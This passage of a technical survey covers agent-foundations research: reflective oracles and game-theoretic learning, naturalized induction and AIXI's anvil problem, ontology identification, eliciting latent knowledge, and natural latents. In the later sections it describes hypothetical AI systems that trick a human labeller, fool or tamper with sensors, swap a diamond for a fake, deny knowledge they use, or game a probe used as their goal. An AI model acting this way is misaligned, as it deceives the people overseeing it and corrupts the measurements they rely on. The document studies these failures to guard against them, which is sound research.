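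When a program never stops, the oracle may divide the missing probability between the outputs 0 and 1 in any way, as long as its answers about the same program and input are consistent. In effect, it completes every program's output probabilities so that they sum to 1.

The proof that a reflective oracle exists resembles the construction of prices for a logical inductor. It uses two infinite tables, each of which constrains the other. The first gives the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each query, and the second gives the probability that each program, at each stage of its run, will output 1. The first table must satisfy the three conditions above. In the second, the value for a program about to toss a fair coin must be the average of the values for its two possible next states. If the program is about to call the oracle, that average is weighted by the probabilities in the first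 table.

Any trial pair of tables therefore determines a set of permitted revisions, which can have more than one member because a query exactly at its threshold may have any answer. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some pair is among its own permitted revisions, and that pair describes a reflective oracle. The theorem requires that any mixture of two permitted revisions is also permitted. This condition would fail if the oracle could never randomise, and L shows that no such oracle exists.

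### Matching pennies with an oracle

Fallenstein and colleagues use the oracle to build an agent. With utilities between 0 and 1, the agent writes a program E that outputs 1 with probability

(expected utility of heads − expected utility of tails + 1) / 2.

This exceeds ½ exactly when heads is better. The agent queries (E, ½) and plays heads if the answer is 1. It never runs its opponent's program to the end, so two such agents do not simulate each other endlessly.

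Let s₁ and s₂ be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 choose heads, and let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0. Player 1 wants a match, so heads is worth s₂ and tails is worth 1 − s₂. By the formula, E₁ then has probability s₂. Player 2 wants a mismatch, so heads is worth 1 − s₁ and tails is worth s₁, and E₂ has probability 1 − s₁.

Suppose s₁ is above ½. Then E₂ is below ½, so the oracle answers 0 and player 2 always plays tails. Since s₂ is then 0, the oracle also answers 0 to player 1, which makes s₁ equal to 0 and contradicts the assumption. If s₁ is below ½, the same reasoning makes it 1, which is also a contradiction. So s₁ must be ½. Then s₂ must also be ½, since any other value would make player 1 certain to play heads or certain to play tails. Both queries are exactly at the threshold, and the oracle must answer each with 0 or 1 with equal probability.

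This is the only Nash equilibrium of the game, and all its randomness comes from the oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues prove in general that agents of this design play a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on their queries. Each player is an ordinary part of the program that describes the other's environment, so nobody has to label it as a player.

### A class that contains its own best replies

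A single round involves no learning, but Leike and colleagues extended the idea to agents like AIXI, which learn over an unlimited future. They fix one reflective oracle and use as hypotheses all the environments that a program can generate with access to that oracle. A Bayesian mixture of these hypotheses belongs to the same class, because the oracle fills in any probability missing from the mixture. For every environment in the class, a program with access to the oracle can follow an optimal policy. It compares two actions using a query with threshold ½, and the oracle breaks ties.

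The agent that plans with the mixture is therefore a program with the same oracle, and its hypotheses include environments that contain such agents. The class also includes every computable strategy, such as tit-for-tat.

Reflective oracles are uncomputable, but Leike and colleagues prove that at least one is *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can keep approaching the right answers but can't tell how close it is. P∞, the limit of a logical inductor's prices, is also limit-computable.

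The program works through a list q₁, q₂, … of all queries. At stage k it proposes answers to the first k queries in multiples of 2⁻ᵏ, runs each program those queries mention for k steps, and checks whether anything observed so far contradicts the answers. If the proposal passes, the program refines it at stage k + 1. If no refinement passes, the program goes back and tries another proposal. It can go back to each stage only finitely often, because each stage has finitely many candidates. It never runs out of candidates, because a rounded version of a true reflective oracle always passes.

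### Known games and unknown games

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) revisits this work. Two of its four authors, Leike and Taylor, wrote the 2016 paper and now judge that it "did not fully correctly formulate or prove a solution" to Kalai and Lehrer's problem. The 2016 paper concentrated on games whose rules the players do not know. For known games, it only asserted that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applied, without constructing the class of strategies that the theorem requires.

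Wyeth and colleagues construct a class of strategies with a grain of truth, meaning that each player gives some probability to the strategy its opponent actually uses. The central step is a single strategy ζ that can represent a player's uncertainty about an opponent. For every strategy π in the class, there is a constant c > 0 such that ζ gives any sequence of moves at least c times the probability that π gives it. An average of all the strategies, weighted by simplicity, may be an incomplete strategy because the weights may add up to less than 1. So ζ is instead a program with a copy of its own code, which queries the oracle about the completed version of itself and uses the answers to calculate its next move. A best reply to ζ is also in the class, so players who use ζ as their beliefs and play best replies to it have a grain of truth.

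The result for known games applies to repeated games with computable payoffs, in which players know their own payoffs and see each other's moves. If all the players are Bayesians who use ζ to model their opponents, then with probability 1 their play eventually comes arbitrarily close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care little about later rounds end up choosing heads and tails about equally often, although Bayesian reasoning doesn't require them to randomise.

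When the game is unknown, Bayesian players can fail even with a grain of truth. In an example from Leike and colleagues, player 1 starts out nearly sure that any departure from repeating heads, heads, tails leads to zero reward forever, and player 2 is nearly sure of the same about any departure from always playing heads. Player 1 then wins two thirds of the rounds and player 2 wins one third. Either could win every round by changing strategy, but neither tries because each expects that doing so would end its rewards.

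*Thompson sampling* overcomes this. The agent draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. The random draws make it explore. If all players do this, then in any computable game, repeated or not, the chance that each one is playing a nearly best reply approaches 1, and limit-computable strategies are enough. The players don't need to know at the start that other players exist. However, they no longer purely maximise expected utility, and they may never learn what would have happened after moves that nobody made.

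Both results are consistent with the impossibility theorems. As Wyeth and colleagues present it, Nachbar's theorem assumes that for every randomising strategy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic strategy whose moves the randising one would each make with at least some fixed positive probability. The oracle's class breaks this assumption because it contains a strategy that, in round t, queries the oracle about what program number t would do and does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class is one of those programs, so in some round it makes a move that the contrary strategy has no chance of making in that round.

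Foster and Young's theorem requires payoffs drawn from a continuous range, and almost every number in such a range is uncomputable. Wyeth and colleagues exclude uncomputable payoffs, and add that the oracle influences a player's beliefs enough to make two actions exactly equal in value. This is a legitimate way for a theory of programs to avoid the theorem, but it depends on exact ties, which a small random change to the payoffs would break.

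### Rules that cover only part of the world

An agent inside a large world may know one regularity in it without having a model of the rest. Suppose every even bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it, while the odd bits follow no computable rule. As Kusum recounts, Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane had shown that the ordinary Solomonoff predictor can fail to learn this repetition if someone chooses the odd bits based on its predictions.

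Kusum proves that the predictor with a reflective oracle succeeds. The theorem covers any *incomplete model* that gives computable lower and upper limits for the probability that the next bit is 1. Let dₜ be the distance between the prediction at step t and the permitted range. If the true process respects the limits, then

expected value of Σ dₜ² ≤ (K + C) · (ln 2) / 2,

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the limits and C is a constant. If K + C is 100, for example, the predictor should miss the range by more than 0.1 at most about 3,500 times in an infinite sequence.

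The proof relies on the class containing its own predictor. Kusum constructs a rival that copies the predictor's forecast if it is within the limits and otherwise moves it to the nearest limit. A program with the oracle can compute the rival, so the rival is one of the predictor's own hypotheses, and the predictor can fall behind it by at most a fixed amount. The theorem concerns only prediction, so it does not settle which of several partial rules an agent should act on.

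### One oracle for everybody

These agents must all consult the same reflective oracle, but many such oracles exist. Suppose two drivers each choose the left or the right side of the road, and each gets 1 if they choose the same side and 0 otherwise. The formula from matching pennies now makes each driver's query depend directly on the other's chance of driving on the left. The consistent answers are left for both, right for both, or even odds for both. Each is a Nash equilibrium, and Fallenstein and colleagues prove that for any equilibrium of such a game, some reflective oracle produces it. Their theory gives no reason to prefer one equilibrium over another. If one driver used an oracle that answers "left" and the other used one that answers "right", they would crash because each would confidently expect the other to choose the same side.

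So the players rely on the oracle for part of what they were supposed to achieve by learning. Nachbar had concluded in 2003 that beliefs which are both learnable and consistent must have "a certain kind of equilibrium assumption" built into them, and a shared oracle looks very much like such an assumption. It is weaker than assuming the players are told which equilibrium to play, since they still start out uncertain among all computable strategies. But Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption critical and find it hard to justify for people. They think it more plausible for members of a common culture, for parts of one mind, or for an agent that also predicts its own actions. Agents that can read each other's code may be able to coordinate without an oracle, using proofs about each other's behavior.

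Limit-computability helps only a little. Two agents could approach the same answers by running the same search for an oracle, with the same list of queries and the same rule for choosing among candidates, but they would still have to agree on the search. The search also sets no time by which its answers must settle, so an agent with more computing time may at any moment hold different answers from its slower opponent. The problem is more manageable for a finite set of queries that refer only to one another and make a limited number of calls. For this case, Fallenstein and colleagues convert the search for consistent answers into an ordinary finite game, so any method for finding Nash equilibria will find those answers.

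### Ruling

- The *grain-of-truth problem* is solved, because the strategies computable with a fixed reflective oracle include every computable strategy and also best replies to beliefs about the class, and the 2014 standard does not require that anyone could run them.

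## World-models that contain the agent

A reflective oracle lets an agent consider worlds with other agents as powerful as itself. But like AIXI, the agents that Leike and colleagues equipped with an oracle interact with the world only by sending actions and receiving *percepts* (observations and rewards). A real machine is made of the same matter as its surroundings, which can also heat, rewire or crush it.

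*Naturalized induction* is the problem of stating what such a machine has to learn. It is a central part of Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's later survey, *Embedded Agency* (2019). Soares and Fallenstein want a formal description of the problem that specifies which environments contain and compute a given agent, what prior over those environments favours the simpler ones, and how to score the agent.

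### Why Solomonoff's answers do not carry over

Solomonoff induction considers all computable environments, gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit of program, and measures success by accuracy in predicting the next observation. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares 2015) explains why each of these choices fails for an agent inside the world. Almost no computable environment contains the agent, and nobody had a good definition of "contains". A simplicity prior needs a definite set of worlds, which must include the real one even if today's physics is mistaken. Predictive accuracy also becomes an unclear measure of success, because an agent could improve its predictions by building new sensors or by making its surroundings duller.

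Limiting the predictor's computation doesn't let it model a world that contains it. Suppose it considers only programs of limited length that run for at most t steps between observations. Running all of them takes more than t steps, so simulating any world that contains the predictor also takes more than t steps. The predictor therefore gives zero probability to every such world.

Soares also describes a game that AIXI's framework cannot express. An agent can take one of the ten prizes in a box, or crack the box and take them all. Cracking it requires a huge calculation, which heats the agent's computer, and the box destroys the prizes if its thermometer detects too much heat. The reward depends on how the agent calculates as well as on what it does, but an environment in AIXI's framework receives only the agent's actions.

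The best-known failure is the *anvil problem*. AIXI gives zero probability to being part of its environment. A machine that approximates it might drop an anvil on its own computer, because it has no hypothesis in which the anvil changes how it thinks.

Cole Wyeth replies to this and similar objections in *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI*. He argues that some of AIXI's hypotheses do resemble death, because they are programs that send a finite number of percepts and then keep running without sending any more. An approximation of AIXI could also notice that its body sometimes fails to carry out its choices, and learn what causes this. People believed for thousands of years that their minds were separate from matter, and the pain they had evolved to feel still protected them. Wyeth finds the overheating example far-fetched.

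These replies make early self-destruction less likely, but a pain signal works only if evolution or a designer has already determined which damage to avoid. Soares wants to show that the standard definition of the problem leaves something out, and a far-fetched game is enough for that.

Paul Christiano had raised a different worry, that an AIXI-like machine might learn physics, conclude that its computer already explains its actions, and decide that its choices make no difference. Wyeth answers that AIXI's hypotheses take actions as free inputs, so they never have to explain them.

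### An AIXI that predicts its own actions

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study *Joint AIXI*, an agent that applies Solomonoff's prior to the whole history of alternating actions and percepts. Each of its hypotheses is a program that must explain the agent's actions as well as its percepts. When the agent considers an action, it gives more weight to programs that predicted that action.

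Wyeth and Hutter test joint AIXI on perhaps the simplest possible environment, in which each percept repeats the action just taken. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane had already studied sequences in which each even bit repeats the odd bit before it. Here the actions are the odd bits and the percepts are the even ones. Wyeth and Hutter use the earlier theorem to show that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never reliably learns the pattern. Infinitely often, the probability it assigns to the correct percept is below 1 by at least some fixed amount, so the probability it assigns to the whole run of percepts tends to zero. Ordinary AIXI keeps that probability above a positive constant, because "the percept repeats the action" is one of its hypotheses whatever the actions are.

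The result depends on how Solomonoff's method calculates the probability of the next bit. Some programs fit the history x and then print nothing more, so M(x0) and M(x1) add up to less than M(x). The version that fails calculates the probability of a 1 as M(x1) / M(x). If the agent divides by M(x0) + M(x1) instead, it eventually predicts correctly in every computable deterministic environment that keeps responding, whatever the actions. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance.

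Both theorems let an adversary choose the actions. Wyeth and Hutter assume this because AIXI's choices are harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, which makes useful guarantees about them hard to find. A working joint AIXI would choose its own actions and might never produce a harmful sequence. People had good reason to suspect that this agent fails, but nobody has proved that it would fail when choosing its own actions.

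Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of AIXI with a reflective oracle, which they call "an excellent (and perhaps underappreciated) approach to embeddedness". With the oracle, the agent's hypotheses include its own behaviour. The serious limitation is that the approach assumes unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself.

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had gone further in 2012 with an agent that is only a collection of bits on the environment's tape. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. Soares objected more specifically that Orseau and Ring require somebody to supply a distribution that already describes our beliefs about the environment. Such a distribution is much of what naturalized induction is supposed to provide.

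### Beliefs about a universe with oneself in it

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) builds on the oracle approach. Its agent has beliefs about *universes*. A universe is a law, possibly probabilistic, that governs the agent's actions and its surroundings together, including any other agents and how all of them learn. The agent updates its beliefs on its own actions as well as its percepts.

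This couples the agent's beliefs about itself to its beliefs about the world. Suppose two AI systems are copies of one model. When one of them sees how it behaves in some situation, it also learns how the other is likely to behave there. A simplicity prior produces this coupling without any special assumption, because it favors universes with shorter descriptions. If an agent's program takes 1,000 bits to describe, two unrelated agents of that size take about 2,000 bits, while two copies take only slightly more than 1,000. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under a Solomonoff prior, the agent's policy and its environment always carry some information about each other.

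The coupling matters most in the *twin prisoner's dilemma*, in which an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. Suppose mutual cooperation pays each player 3, mutual defection pays each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. If the agent thinks that the twin will make the same choice with probability q, then

EU(cooperate) = 3q and EU(defect) = q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 4q.

Cooperation is better whenever q is above 5/7. With an exact copy, q is 1, so the agent expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. An agent with uncoupled beliefs assigns a fixed probability p to the twin cooperating, regardless of its own choice. It expects 3p from cooperating and 1 + 4p from defecting, so it always defects.

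Philosophers already knew that an agent who treats its own choice as evidence will cooperate with a twin. Meulemans and colleagues add a way for agents to learn how similar they are without reading each other's code or receiving a similarity score. They also define an *embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is best given the real similarities between the agents, and a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which it is best given what that agent believes about those similarities. If the agents' priors contain a grain of truth, their play converges to an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues meet this condition by using a Solomonoff prior with reflective oracles, over a class of universes that includes every computable one.

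The usual objection is that one player's choice does not cause the other's, and defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the twin does. Meulemans and colleagues reply that this reasoning ignores a real regularity in the world. A separate weakness is that the convergence theorem guarantees only the subjective equilibrium, so an agent may keep a mistaken belief about an action because it never tries it.

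These agents can at least consider a universe in which their actions become noise after the anvil hits them. But a universe still has to produce a history of one agent's actions and percepts, so the theory describes the whole world from that agent's point of view.

### Hypotheses that leave something out

All these agents need their hypotheses to include the true world, or something very close to it. An agent with limited computing power cannot expect to meet this requirement, since it can't hold a full description of something larger than itself. In the 2022 AXRP podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy explains that she and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for this situation.

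An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The agent does not treat some members of the set as more likely than others. It finds each policy's worst expected result across the set and chooses the policy for which that result is best. Suppose all it knows about a coin is that the chance of heads is between 40% and 70%. A bet that wins or loses $1 has a worst expected result of −$0.20 on heads and −$0.40 on tails, so the agent declines both.

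The advantage is that a hypothesis can be true without being complete. For example, the hypothesis "every even bit repeats the bit before it" is represented by the set of all distributions in which this holds, however the odd bits arise. If the real process is in the set, the agent's expected result is at least as good as the worst case it calculated. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane had proved that one version of Solomonoff's predictor learns partial rules like this one, but infra-Bayesianism also gives an agent a way to act on them. The drawback is that an agent with very vague hypotheses will be so cautious that it turns down many bets it would have won.

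### Which programs is the world running?

*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) applies these sets of distributions to naturalized induction. Kosoy and Appel object that AIXI measures simplicity from its own viewpoint. For example, "If every pixel of my camera goes black, the laws of physics change" is a simple hypothesis in terms of camera readings, so AIXI gives it a fair amount of weight. But the same hypothesis is extremely complicated in terms of particles and fields, because a camera is a complicated object with no special place in physics.

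Their agent therefore has joint beliefs about the state of the physical world and the outputs of programs. It locates itself by working out which programs the world is running, including its own. A universal computer can run any program, and *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) uses this fact to define environments that can simulate any agent, though an environment that can run a program may not be running it.

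Kosoy and Appel test whether a program is running by checking whether anything physical depends on its output. For each possible state of affairs, their *bridge transform* adds a set α, each member of which assigns outputs to all programs in a way that is consistent with the physical world. A program is running if every member of α gives it the same output. Marcus Ogren illustrates this in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) with the calculation 7 × 9. If some members of α give 16 and others 42, then nobody has worked out the product, and nobody has laid out 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid.

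The test also works with partial evidence. Suppose a lamp lights with probability 90% if a program outputs 1 and 30% if it outputs 0, and the agent knows nothing else about the output. One of Kosoy and Appel's theorems then gives a probability of at least 90% − 30% = 60% that the world is running the program.

A hypothesis may contain no copies of the agent, one copy or several. The agent's losses depend on which programs are running and what they output, so it can care about things it never observes. Kosoy and Appel score an agent by comparing it with policies drawn at random from some baseline:

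g = −log P(a random policy does at least as well as the agent).

With logarithms to base 2, a score of 10 means that about one random policy in a thousand does as well. As a check on the theory, a proof shows that it agrees with the ordinary calculation when an agent is separate from its environment.

The prior is the weak point. Kosoy and Appel want one that favours simple physics, but they leave defining a natural counterpart of Solomonoff's prior to future work. Their definitions also cover only finite sets of programs and physical states, over a finite time. About a year later, Kosoy reported little progress on the open problems and no new flaws.

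She considered the *monotonicity principle* the strongest objection. The bridge transform never rules out that the world is running more programs than it seems to be, because a closer look might reveal them. An agent that prepares for the worst would then act as if any computation it disliked were already running. Kosoy and Appel therefore allow only preferences on which running more programs never makes things worse. This means that no world can be worse than nothing at all, although people can easily imagine one that is. For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, it also makes death the worst possible outcome.

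Ogren removes the restriction by keeping only the possibilities in which as few programs run as the hypothesis allows. Kosoy and Appel considered a similar fix in 2021 but were wary of it, because a more detailed description of the world would no longer always sharpen the agent's beliefs about which programs are running. They expected this to interfere with learning.

### Moving the boundary

Garrabrant's *Cartesian frames*, introduced in 2020, keep a boundary between agent and world but let the theorist choose where to draw it. A frame is a table built on a set of possible worlds. Its rows are the agent's options, its columns are the environment's options, and each cell holds the resulting world. The same set of worlds has many frames, so "the agent" can be a person, a committee or one member of it. An agent can guarantee a fact if the fact holds in every cell of at least one row. Frames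 contain no probabilities, so they help to describe agents inside a world but do not specify what an agent should believe about it.

| Approach | Which worlds contain the agent? | Simplicity prior | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint AIXI | No definition; all programs that generate actions and percepts count | Solomonoff's, over histories | Total reward |
| Universes with a reflective oracle | No definition; universes that mispredict the agent's actions lose weight | Solomonoff's, extended to programs with the oracle | Total reward |
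| Infra-Bayesian physicalism | Those that run its program (finite cases) | No natural candidate yet | Comparison with random policies |
| Cartesian frames | Depends on where one draws the boundary | None | None |

### Ruling

- *Naturalized induction* is partly solved, because for finite cases Kosoy and Appel can determine which worlds run the agent and can score it there, but the available simplicity priors cover only histories of actions and percepts, not those physical worlds.

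## Finding the intended goal inside a learned world-model

Kosoy and Appel's agent looks only for its own program in its model of the world. An agent with a goal must also find whatever the goal is about. Suppose the goal is to make diamond, and the programmers define diamond by its atomic structure. To score a possible future, the agent has to find atoms in its model. This may be manageable while the model describes atoms. But if the agent learns quantum physics, its new model may describe only fields, and the definition would no longer match anything in it.

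The *ontology* of a goal or a model is the kinds of thing it refers to. Soares and Fallenstein's problem *Ontology Identification* is how to find a goal's ontology inside a world-model, and which types of world-model make this possible. Their problem *Multi-Level World-Models* is how a system can build such a model from sense data. They need to solve both because they expect systems to learn goals from labelled examples. If people label parts of the system's model, the labels may become useless when the model changes. If people label observations instead, the system has to work out which objects in its model the labels refer to.

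The 2016 problem, *Generalizable Environmental Goals*, is the same difficulty arising in training, where the system learns about the world only through its sensors.

### A sandwich, a picture and an illusion

Taylor and colleagues imagine training a system to put food in a room. It receives readings from a camera and a scale, and a person presses a button whenever there is food. They compare three outcomes:

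- In state A, there is a real sandwich in the room.
- In state B, the system has put a printed picture of a sandwich in front of the camera and a rock of the right weight on the scale, and has tricked the person into pressing the button.
- In state C, the system has unplugged its sensors and connected itself to a virtual world that looks exactly like A.

The training data cannot distinguish these outcomes. Adding sensors makes cheating harder, but Taylor and colleagues doubt this will work for highly capable systems. They want a goal that gives a low score to fooling every sensor at once, even if the system knows how to do it.

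Some earlier proposals replaced reward with a utility function over states of the world. Tom Everitt and Hutter showed in 2016 that an agent can sometimes treat its reward as evidence about that function instead of as the measure of success. But somebody still has to specify how the agent represents a state of the world and which utility functions it should consider likely.

Taylor and colleagues suggest starting from a state G in which there is certainly a sandwich, because a person has just put one there while the system watched. The system then learns a *feature map* φ, which reduces each very detailed state to a short list of numbers, and scores a state S by how close it is to G:

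U(S) = −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖.

The features could be whatever best helps predict future observations. A and B look alike at first, but moving the camera would expose the picture, so their features should differ. C is harder to tell apart from A, because the virtual world can imitate A whatever the system does next.

The proposed remedy is to allow only features that change slowly. In C′, the state just before C, the system could still leave the illusion and see that there is no sandwich, so φ(C′) should be far from φ(A). Suppose the distance is 10 and the features can move by at most 2 in one step. Then φ(C) is at least 8 away from φ(A), and the illusion scores worse than the sandwich.

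Taylor and colleagues present this as an idea that still needs formal and experimental work, and it has obvious gaps. The limit applies to single steps, so four more steps inside the illusion could bring the features to φ(A). A real sandwich can also arrive suddenly, so a limit strict enough to exclude the illusion might keep the features from reflecting the real sandwich.

### Asking a model what it knows

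Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wanted to ask the system what is really happening, rather than build the goal into its features. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a vault that protects a diamond. A *predictor* forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and a search picks actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those actions may replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. If the predictor still forecasts the video correctly, it must have *latent knowledge* of the tampering, meaning that something in its calculation reflects it.

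To get at this knowledge, people add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal calculation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would do perfectly in this training:

- The *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into human concepts. For example, if the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator looks for the point with the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault.
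- The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

They differ only when the video would fool a person, which is when the answer matters most. If the people who label the training cases make mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces those mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues look for a fix by playing a game in which one side proposes a training method and the other describes a possible world where that method produces a bad reporter. They find such a world for every method they propose.

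| Proposed fix | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| A person operates the vault, tries to fool other people and labels the results | A reporter that reasons as well as possible with human concepts detects all these tricks, but misses one based on physics that people do not know |
| AI assistants teach people what they are missing | Training a predictor may produce knowledge more cheaply than any scientific process that people can follow |
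| People adopt whichever world-model lets them predict best | The best model may contain no variable for "diamond" |
| Penalise complicated reporters | If the predictor is large enough, translating it is more complicated than simulating a person |
| Penalise slow reporters | Simulating a person may be cheap in all the training cases |
| Penalise reporters that rely on late stages of the predictor's calculation | The predictor may work out what people will believe before it works out what is true, as when a robber first tampers with the camera and then steals only if nobody can notice |
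| Penalise reporters that work with many different predictors | A human simulator can check that it has the expected predictor and give nonsense answers with any other |
| Penalise answers that do not fit together across cases | A reporter may learn to pass every consistency check that people can apply |

The missing variable for "diamond" is the same problem MIRI described in 2014, and ARC describes its core difficulty as closely related to ontology identification. The later fixes are meant to make training produce the translator rather than the other reporter, even when both give the same answers.

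These counterexamples only have to be possible, not likely, because Christiano and colleagues want a method that works however training happens to shape the predictor. Some are weaker than others. Nobody has ruled out a set of training cases on which simulating a person is always slower than translating, and Christiano and colleagues call their own argument against consistency checks "very far from watertight". Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%. More optimistic researchers expect that a reporter trained on easy questions will simply turn out to answer hard ones honestly, which experiments can test.

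### Experiments with wrong answers and tampered sensors

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained 96 language models, eight on each of twelve true-or-false tasks. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained the name Bob. In the addition task, a model with Bob in the prompt accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, as in 14 + 23 = 47.

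The researchers then trained *probes*, simple formulas that compute a score from a model's internal activity. A probe trained on Alice's questions could learn to track either the truth or what the model will answer, much as a reporter could become a translator or a simulator. Testing the probe on Bob's questions shows which of the two it learned.

Each probe's score is the chance that it rates a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. On Bob's hard questions, a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers averaged 0.53. The comparable figure for a probe trained with correct answers on Alice's questions was 0.87. The best method, trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions, closed 75% of that gap, which corresponds to a score of about 0.79. It closed 89% when it did not have to generalize from easy to hard questions.

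This is encouraging, because the probes mostly tracked the truth even though their training did not require it. Methods that need almost no labels did much worse, which is a problem because people lack labels in the hardest cases. One such method, which looks for a quantity that behaves consistently between a statement and its negation, closed only 15% of the gap when trained on all the questions.

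Mallen and colleagues also built a detector that flags unusual internal activity. They trained it only on Alice's easy questions, and it distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with a score of 0.95. However, the prompts differ in the name as well as in the kind of answer, so the detector may partly be responding to the name.

*Measurement tampering* is closer to the sandwich problem. It means interfering with sensors so that they falsely indicate success. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger and colleagues, 2023) provides tests in which a model learns to predict several measurements of an outcome. A detection method may train only on examples where the measurements are accurate, and must then predict the real outcome where they are not. Unlike Mallen and colleagues, Roger and colleagues do not train knowledge of the real outcome into the model, so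 a detection method may fail because the model never had that knowledge. For future work, they list better benchmarks, training a system that acts, and measuring success more directly.

### Hidden knowledge in newer models

Later researchers looked for knowledge that a model has but does not state. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt. They recovered it both by questioning the model and by examining its internal activity.

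The second method is not always better. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), three families of models learned to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model, for example, gave replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. In every setting, the most effective techniques relied on writing the opening words of the reply and letting the model continue, which requires no access to its internal activity.

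*MechELK* (2026) combines several interpretability tools to find internal features that carry knowledge, test whether they affect the model's behaviour, and bring that knowledge out. It reports finding latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a model to have an alternate personality that reports on the model's internal states. That personality is a reporter, so it too could be a human simulator.

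These results are good evidence that language models contain usable versions of many human concepts, including truth and a user's gender, but much weaker evidence about the vault. Researchers can score a method only if they know the right answers, so Mallen and colleagues had to use questions that people can check. A method can therefore pass all of these tests and still fail on a fact that no person could verify. If people used a probe as a powerful planner's goal, the planner might also search for actions that make the probe give a favorable reading, and the tests don't include such a search.

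### Concepts that carry over between models

A more basic question is whether a human concept must have any counterpart in another system's model. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove that it must under certain conditions. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden, or *latent*, variables. X₁ and X₂ might be the detailed states of two well-separated parts of a gas. A latent variable Λ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

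- *Mediation*: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ. Once the temperature is known, the details of one part of the gas give no further information about the other.
- *Redundancy*: X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂. The temperature can be measured in either part.

Suppose a person uses Λ and a machine uses latent variables Λ′ that also satisfy mediation. The person can be sure that Λ is a function of Λ′, whichever Λ′ the machine uses, if and only if Λ is natural.

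The exact version has a short proof. Once Λ′ is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent, but the value of Λ calculated from X₁ always equals the value calculated from X₂. Two independent quantities are always equal only if they are constant, so Λ′ determines Λ. Conversely, the machine might use X₁ or X₂ itself as its latent variable, since each trivially satisfies mediation. The person's guarantee covers both cases only if each observation alone determines Λ.

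If the conditions hold only approximately, the remaining uncertainty about Λ is still limited:

H(Λ | Λ′) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red,

where the two errors, in bits, measure how far Λ′ falls short of mediation and Λ of redundancy. For example, suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in each batch. The two batches usually agree, with an average remaining uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The flips are independent given the bias, so ε_med is 0, and the bias determines the majority side to within about 0.12 bits.

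The theorem shows that a translation exists, but Wentworth and Lorell note that the agents still have to work out which words refer to which latents. Many pairs of observations have no natural latent at all. The result can also fail when the agents' predictions are only nearly equal, as *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* showed in 2024. For example, suppose one agent is almost certain that a million-bit channel copies its input, and another is almost certain that the channel's output is unrelated noise, but each gives the other's theory a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰. Their predictions differ by only about 50 bits of KL divergence. Yet the first agent has a nearly perfect natural latent with a million bits of information, while the second agent's has none.

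Redundancy is the more serious obstacle in the vault example. If X₁ is a video that somebody may have faked, it doesn't determine whether the diamond is there. The theorem therefore doesn't cover "the diamond is there" in the cases that worry Christiano and colleagues, unless people can find other observations that tampering doesn't affect.

A weaker form of redundancy is easier to look for in data. It requires only that each of X₁, X₂ and Λ mediates between the other two. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* claimed that whenever such a latent exists, one that meets the stricter condition does too. The original proof contained a mistake, but a computer-checked proof followed in August 2026. That proof allows the total error to grow by a factor of 1,771, which later proofs reduced to 96. Even with the smaller factor, the guarantee is useful only when the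 initial errors are very small.

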